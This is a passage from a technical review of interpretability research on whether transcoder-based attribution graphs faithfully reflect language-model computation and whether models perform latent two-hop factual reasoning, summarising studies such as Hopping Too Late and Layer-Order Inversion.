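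The training objective encourages such merging because its sparsity penalty, $\tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\,a)$, uses a single norm over everything a feature writes to all layers. Suppose $c = 1$ and the feature's activity $a$ is 1. If the feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, the penalty is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a later layer, the combined length is $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty rises to 0.89, an increase of about 0.13. Using a second feature for the later layer would instead add 0.76, about six times as much.

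*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small hand-built network whose steps are known. The network's first layer computes whether two inputs differ and whether two others differ, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every output using only first-layer features, which act as a lookup table for combinations of inputs. Someone reading the resulting graph would conclude that the network did everything in one step.

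This matters for interventions even if the answers are right. Disabling the second layer's neuron destroys the real network's answer, but the graph contains no second-layer feature to suggest that it would. A lookup table is unusually easy to build for the toy network, which has only sixteen possible inputs, but a transcoder with 30 million features could have room for a separate feature for every well-known city. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

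Merging is a second reason, besides imprecise labels, to doubt the apparent shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" on the Dallas prompt. A "Dallas" feature in an early layer could write the model's later Texas signal directly, with no separate Texas feature. Haiku does have Texas features, so the merging wasn't complete, but part of the apparent shortcut could still be a Texas step merged into the "Dallas" feature. A per-layer graph of the same prompt would help settle this, as would swapping Texas for another state along directions found without a transcoder.

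### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Transcoders trained on varied inputs easily found this solution. But when one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that particular input. The original layer has nothing of the kind. The transcoder gained from it because the ordinary solution needs three active features for this input, and the new one needs only one.

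In the first three places, such a feature could multiply the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ by $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. On the repeated input this gives $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the real layer gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the feature gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The error appears only when someone changes the input, so measuring reconstruction on the original data would not reveal it.

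The text used to train transcoders presumably also repeats familiar facts many times. A transcoder might therefore memorise a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, even if the model itself computes the answer through Texas. A direct connection in the graph needs its own test, just as the Texas route does.

Olah also suggests that the problem may be limited, because a transcoder has to match the model's real activity after every layer and so has few opportunities to use a different method. Similarly, two sorting programs that have the same contents in memory after every step are probably using the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because an early feature can supply a later layer's output without following the steps in between.

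*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides another defence, using an MLP whose output is a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder recovered vectors closer to the true ones than a sparse autoencoder did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 per cent higher. So modelling a layer's computation can recover more of its structure than modelling its output alone. But this network was designed to have sparse components, and an ordinary language model may not divide into components as neatly.

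Evidence from ordinary models is less reassuring. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the real MLP, which describe how each responds to small changes in its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, and nearly all of it came from features that closely matched individual neurons. The other features alone reached about 0.05 and were also less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

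A similarity of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds. Olah argues that superposition should blur the real Jacobian, because changing a feature spread over many neurons also slightly affects the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder should ignore these side effects. Suppose the real Jacobian has one important direction of strength 1 and forty side effects of strength 0.5. A transcoder that captured the important direction perfectly and ignored the rest would score $1/\sqrt{1 + 40 \times 0.25} \approx 0.30$. But this doesn't explain why the features without a matching neuron contribute so little, even though transcoders are trained mainly to recover concepts spread over many neurons.

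Shabalin and Piotrowski tested small changes, whereas researchers check graphs with large interventions. They mostly studied per-layer transcoders, but also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In these, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the real computation. The evidence is indirect, because a real feature spread over several layers might not resemble a single neuron either.

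### Making the substitute more faithful

One remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to changes as the model does. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation, but one can estimate the penalty by multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the feature for the repeated input but slightly distorted the remaining features. A transcoder could also artificially lower the penalty by adding features that barely activate but have steep slopes. Olah presents the method as a first step and has shown only that it works on a toy problem.

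Addressing the merging of steps needs a different change. Penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately would remove the lower penalty it gets for writing to several layers together. Allowing features to write only to the next few layers would prevent the longest jumps, but the graph would contain more repeated features.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose replacing the features themselves. Their substitute for an MLP is

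$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t\,x$$

The function $\phi$ determines whether transform $t$ is active, and the matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ then change the whole input vector. A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, so a transcoder needs separate features to turn Texas into Austin and California into Sacramento. A single "capital of" transform could in principle do both.

In the 18-layer model, these mixtures matched the real Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' match also seemed to get worse as they got larger, while the mixtures' match was more stable. In one layer of Haiku, the smallest mixtures reconstructed the MLP's output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

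The results are preliminary, and graphs with transforms are harder to read. Some transforms carry out interpretable steps, but others seem redundant. In one graph, a "France" feature activates a "Paris" feature through a transform specific to France, so the transform explains little about how the model looks up capitals in general.

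## Answers that do not pass through the intermediate concept

The Dallas graph includes a direct route from "Dallas" to "say Austin", but imprecise labels or merged steps could have produced it. Researchers can also look for shortcuts without examining the model's internals, by changing the question so that a two-step lookup should no longer lead to the original answer and checking whether the model still gives that answer.

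### Removing part of the question

*Hopping Too Late* describes two tests for answers that bypass the intermediate concept in questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Removing the subject leaves "The spouse of the performer is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably just naming a popular person. Removing the relation instead leaves "The spouse of Imagine is", which detects models that associate the song directly with Yoko Ono. The researchers dropped a question if the model answered either shortened version correctly, which removed 10 to 14 per cent of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The proportion could be much higher among the questions that a model gets right, because the filter only removes a question if the model can produce its answer.

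For the Dallas prompt, the shortened versions would be "The capital of the state is" and "The capital of Dallas is". A model might complete the second with "Austin" because of a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. But it might also process the prompt as a request for the capital of Texas, and so use the intermediate concept. The tests can also miss shortcuts, since a model may need the full wording to retrieve a memorised answer.

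With a stricter filter, researchers search the training text for passages that mention both the subject and the answer, and drop the question if they find any. This would exclude the Dallas question. Few developers publish their training text, so researchers usually have to search public collections instead and can't be sure that the pair was absent from the text the model was trained on.

Another check is to change the subject. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi replaced the subject of each question with one that had a different intermediate, much like changing Dallas to Oakland. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer to 7.9 per cent of the questions. This check detects answers that don't depend on the subject, but it would miss a model that had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin and Oakland with Sacramento.

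Invented facts avoid most of these problems. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The second result is strong evidence of a two-step lookup, because no training text could have linked the invented subject to the answer.

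### Newer scores on questions that resist shortcuts

When Yang and colleagues studied unwritten two-hop reasoning in 2024, they found that models often carried out the first hop but failed at the second. More recent models do considerably better, even on questions designed to prevent shortcuts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are with filler tokens:

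| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. These results are from January 2026, so current models may well do better. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. The experiment counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

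Multi-hop questions seem to be difficult partly because the model has to recall each fact from memory in time for the next step, and not only because of the number of steps. When the prompt supplied a table of facts for each hop and repeated the question, so that the task only required matching text, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75 per cent of those with four hops. The model can evidently carry out several steps in sequence without writing them down.

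### When the answer is readable before the intermediate

If a model works through the hops in order, its intermediate concept should become readable at an earlier layer than its answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. It uses only questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop. It decodes the vectors at the subject and at the last token with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into another prompt and has the model describe it. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each concept appeared.

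| Model | Hops | First intermediate, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions in Llama, the answer appears on average more than a layer before the first intermediate. This is the *layer-order inversion* of the title. It doesn't occur on average in two-hop questions, but individual questions vary a lot. Among the Llama questions for which both concepts were readable, the answer came first in 37 per cent of two-hop questions, 46 per cent of three-hop questions and 70 per cent of four-hop questions.

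The researchers explain this with a *recall-and-extract* account, which extends the three stages that Geva and colleagues proposed for single facts. Early MLPs recall many facts that the text so far makes likely, including some that belong to later hops. Attention in deeper layers then selects the ones relevant to the answer. A model may therefore recall a likely answer at the last token before it has worked out the intermediates. If we consider only the hop-by-hop route and direct recall, the probability of the right answer is roughly

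$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{hops}}\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i + w_{\text{direct}}\,q$$

where $w_{\text{hops}}$ and $w_{\text{direct}}$ are the probabilities of taking each route, $p_i$ is the chance that hop $i$ succeeds and $q$ is the chance that direct recall succeeds. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, each hop succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and direct recall succeeds half the time. With two hops, the routes contribute 0.45 and 0.15, so direct recall supplies a quarter of the correct answers. With four hops, the hop-by-hop contribution falls to 0.29 and direct recall supplies about a third.

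This could explain why inversion becomes more common as hops are added, provided that direct recall doesn't become harder too. But the formula can fit almost any order of readouts with a suitable choice of weights.

### How far to trust the early readouts

Patchscopes is noisy in early layers. The vectors there contain little context, so the model often produces nearly random text, and common names, such as those of countries, can match the answer by chance. Trying many continuations makes such a match more likely. If researchers insert each vector at all 32 layers of the second prompt and generate three continuations each time, they get 96 continuations per vector. Even if only 1 per cent of random continuations named the answer, the probability of at least one match would be $1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 62$ per cent.

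The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the 10% of continuations most similar to the question. The inversion on four-hop questions in Llama remained but shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on whether they selected the continuations separately for each question or across the whole dataset. But this filter can't remove sensible guesses. If the question asks for a continent, "Europe" is similar to the question and quite likely to be right. A better control would be to count how often the answer to another question of the same form appears in the same layers.

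Llama 3 8B's accuracy is another reason to suspect guessing. It answered 275 of the study's 840 four-hop questions correctly (33 per cent) but only 26 per cent of the three-hop questions. Much stronger models scored near chance on the four-hop questions designed to resist shortcuts. Many of the MQuAKE questions are therefore probably easier to guess, and the researchers didn't exclude questions that the model could answer in shortened form. If Llama guessed some answers, we would expect those answers to appear early.

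It is also unclear whether Llama uses the early answer. The researchers copied early-layer activity from a run with a noised subject into a normal run. In GPT-J, this hurt the answer more at the last few tokens than at the subject, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama, it had much less effect at the last tokens than at the subject. Llama therefore depended little on early activity at the end of the question, even though it showed the inversion on four-hop questions. GPT-J depended on that activity more but showed no inversion in the averages. The researchers hypothesize that early recall works like an intuition that can bias the final choice.

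### Several sets of layers for one fact

An answer can also bypass the particular layers that a researcher has traced. Hochman and colleagues studied this for single facts, using 2,000 prompts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for a *minimal* set of layers, one that is enough to produce the answer but fails if any layer is removed. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they looked for the layers that the vectors at "Angela Merkel" have to pass through before the model can answer "German". The comparison prompt was about Bill Gates, and its answer was "English". Their method has three parts:

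1. *Lock.* They take the subject's vectors after one layer and copy them into all later layers, so that nothing further happens to the subject. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks where the necessary processing ends.
2. *Isolate.* They pass the subject's vectors only through a chosen set of layers, sending the output of each directly to the next one in the set. The skipped layers receive vectors from the Bill Gates prompt, so any information they send to later tokens favours "English".
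3. *Search.* Starting from the subject's input vectors, they jump to the latest layer that still allows the right answer, keep that layer, and jump again from there. They stop when locking the result is enough to produce the answer.

In their illustration, locking works from layer 9. Jumping straight to layer 5 produces "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German", and the next jump can go to layer 8.

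To find alternative sets, they repeated the search but allowed it to continue past the layer found in the first step. In the average sizes below, the input vectors count as one layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average size of the first set | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average layer where it ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Facts whose first set skips a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
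| Facts with a different second set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average size of the second set | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where it ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The evidence for gaps is much stronger in Qwen than in Llama, where two-thirds of the first sets have none and the average number of skipped layers is only 0.7. The evidence for alternative sets is strong in both models. For about a third of the facts, Hochman and colleagues could combine the beginning of one set with the end of the other and still get the right answer. They may have missed further sets, because their search always takes the longest available jump instead of trying every combination.

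The depth of the second sets depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest vector from the set instead of the Bill Gates vectors, the sets stayed about the same size, but the second set in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, almost four layers later. Hochman and colleagues suspect that conflicting information about the wrong person forces the model to reach the answer in earlier layers.

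Every layer in a minimal set is necessary while the layers outside the set are blocked. In a normal run, disabling one of these layers may not change the answer, because another set may still be enough to produce it.

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might work out Texas in more than one set of layers. If a researcher removes Texas from layers 4 to 8 and the model still answers "Austin", it may have used a shortcut that skips Texas, or it may have worked out Texas again at layer 12. To show that the answer doesn't need Texas, the researcher would have to keep Texas out of every layer and position where it could reappear.

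A missing readout is also weak evidence for a shortcut. Hochman and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the subject's vectors along the first sets and recovered the subject's full name for only 13 per cent of facts in Llama and 9 per cent in Qwen. Yet the models had evidently identified the subject well enough to recall a fact about it.

### When the first hop finishes too late

A model can also fail to use an intermediate concept when it should. *Hopping Too Late* compares questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could recall both facts. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes first found the intermediate concept at the subject's position at layer 8.9 on average for correct answers and layer 11.9 for wrong ones. Important information first moved from the subject to the last token at layer 10.2 for correct answers and layer 7.5 for wrong ones. On the questions it got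 wrong, the model seems to have started sending information to the last token before it had computed the intermediate concept.

The pattern is less consistent across the six models in the study. In two of them, the intermediate concept appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. The study also used different criteria to detect the transfer for correct and wrong answers. When the researchers blocked attention from the subject, any change in a wrong answer counted as evidence that the information mattered, but a correct answer counted only if it became wrong. The looser criterion could make the transfer look earlier for wrong answers.

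If the intermediate concept appears in too late a layer, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. *Back-patching* tests this by saving a vector from a later layer, running the same prompt again, and inserting the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the model use the earlier layers again, now with a more fully processed vector. For 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

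This measure of success is generous, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer and only one pair has to work. Some of the successes may be luck, and the researchers acknowledge that the method isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance. *Layer-Order Inversion* offers another possible explanation, that back-patching helps by increasing early recall of the answer. Both explanations predict an improvement, so this experiment doesn't favour either.

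### Facts that the model has never had to combine

Pretrained models have seen so much text that it's hard to know which facts they have met together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this by training small transformers from scratch on facts about 2,000 artificial entities. The first model had eight layers. It learned all 40,000 facts individually, but the researchers kept 5 per cent of them out of the two-hop training questions. They then tested it on new two-hop questions. The table also gives results for a modified, "looped" model:

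| First fact used in two-hop training? | Second fact used in two-hop training? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could handle an unfamiliar first hop but not an unfamiliar second hop. In the Dallas example, it might have learned that Austin is the capital of Texas and still be unable to use that fact after inferring Texas from a city, if no training question had required it to.

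Zhang and colleagues think this is because the upper layers learn a different task from single facts than the one two-hop questions require. When the question names Texas, the lower layers can find Austin, and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. When the question names Dallas, the lower layers find Texas, so the upper layers have to look up the capital. Consistent with this, a simple linear function could predict the model's final vector from the vector at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

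Two remedies support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the excluded facts, supplying the entities and relations as internal vectors instead of words. Performance on the failing questions improved substantially, even though this training contained no two-hop questions. The second remedy is a looped model, which uses the same four layers twice so that the second pass can apply any lookup the first pass has learned. This is somewhat like back-patching, except that the model is trained with the repetition in place. On natural-language questions, looped models correctly answered 74 to 79 per cent when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 62 to 66 per cent when both facts were.

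*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a model can learn to combine "A leads to B" with "B leads to C" only if its training also includes examples in which B leads to itself. Zhang and colleagues' transformers learned to combine facts without such examples, but their training included other two-hop questions. The requirement therefore doesn't seem to apply to models trained directly on combining facts.

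### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi looked for the cause of failure in the first hop instead. Shi fine-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on new, false facts, such as that gelato was created in Portugal. The models could repeat 97 to 100 per cent of these facts. But when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 still answered "Rome".

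After fine-tuning, each of the three models answered about 30 per cent of the 213 questions of this kind correctly. Before fine-tuning, they had correctly answered 51 to 54 per cent of the corresponding questions about the original facts. Many of the wrong answers were the intermediate itself, such as "Latvia" when the question was about the country's official language. The models had apparently learned to output the new country when the edited fact came up, even if the question was about something else.

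Shi tested whether the second hop still worked by replacing the intermediate's vector in the middle layers with the original model's vector for the new country. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose to about 55 per cent, from a starting point of 21 to 28 per cent depending on the fine-tuning method. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The second hop was therefore largely intact but was not receiving the new country.

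Shi then changed the fine-tuning so that the model would represent the new country in a form that the second hop could use. The method adds this term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the vector at layer $t$ at the end of a description such as "the country of origin of gelato", and $e_t$ is the original model's vector for "Portugal" in the sentence "This is about Portugal". The term is small when the description and the name produce similar vectors. Another term is meant to keep related facts unchanged. Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than the models had achieved with their original knowledge. The method still made Qwen2.5 lose about a third of the facts it could recall about other subjects of the same relation, but ordinary fine-tuning made it lose well over half.

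The same problem may affect facts that models learn in the usual way. Shi used the new method to retrain Qwen2.5 on facts it already knew, then asked it two-hop questions whose second relation had not appeared in that training. When the model knew both facts separately, its accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent with the new method but fell to 57 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. New information is unlikely to explain the improvement, so at least some of the original failures probably came from how the model represented the intermediate concept.

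### Which findings conflict

The August and November studies tested different things, which is why their results seem to conflict about which hop fails. Zhang and colleagues kept certain facts from ever serving as a second hop. Shi changed the first fact and relied on a second one that the model had learned from ordinary text, which had probably trained it to use that fact in many contexts. Either hop can fail, depending on what the model has learned. This could also explain why the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one.

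Shi's patch could help identify the cause of the failures in *Hopping Too Late*. A researcher could replace the intermediate's vector with one from a prompt that names John Lennon directly. If the model then answered "Yoko Ono", the first hop had probably failed to supply a usable intermediate in time. If the model still failed, the problem would more likely be in the second hop or in the transfer of information to the last token.

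Differences in training and in the questions could explain another apparent conflict. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to answer two-hop questions barely emerges in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Its questions ask for a person's birth year, which the model has to find through another person born in the same year, and most models scored near random guessing. Llama 3 8B answered about half of the original questions in Shi's experiment, but it was trained on far more text, and those questions may have been easier to guess.

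The disagreement over the order of the steps is more substantial, because *Hopping Too Late* and *Layer-Order Inversion* both apply the same method, Patchscopes, to the same model, Llama 3 8B. Both find that, on average, the intermediate concept in a two-hop question appears at the subject before the answer appears at the last token. But in 37 per cent of two-hop questions, the answer appeared first. If the readouts are right, this contradicts the claim that a model always finishes the first hop before it finds the answer.

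The absolute layer numbers are less reliable than this comparison might suggest. Two studies used the same model and nearly the same procedure, but the intermediate concept first appears at layer 8.9 on average in one and 4.6 in the other. This difference, presumably due to the choice of questions, is about three times as large as the inversion on four-hop questions.

Interventions test the order more directly than readouts do. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected from a two-step lookup. This doesn't contradict the inversion in Llama, because the swaps were done on a different model with questions that had fewer hops, and they tested where a concept affects the output rather than where it first becomes readable. Nobody has yet tried both swaps on the four-hop questions for which *Layer-Order Inversion*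 found that the answer became readable first.
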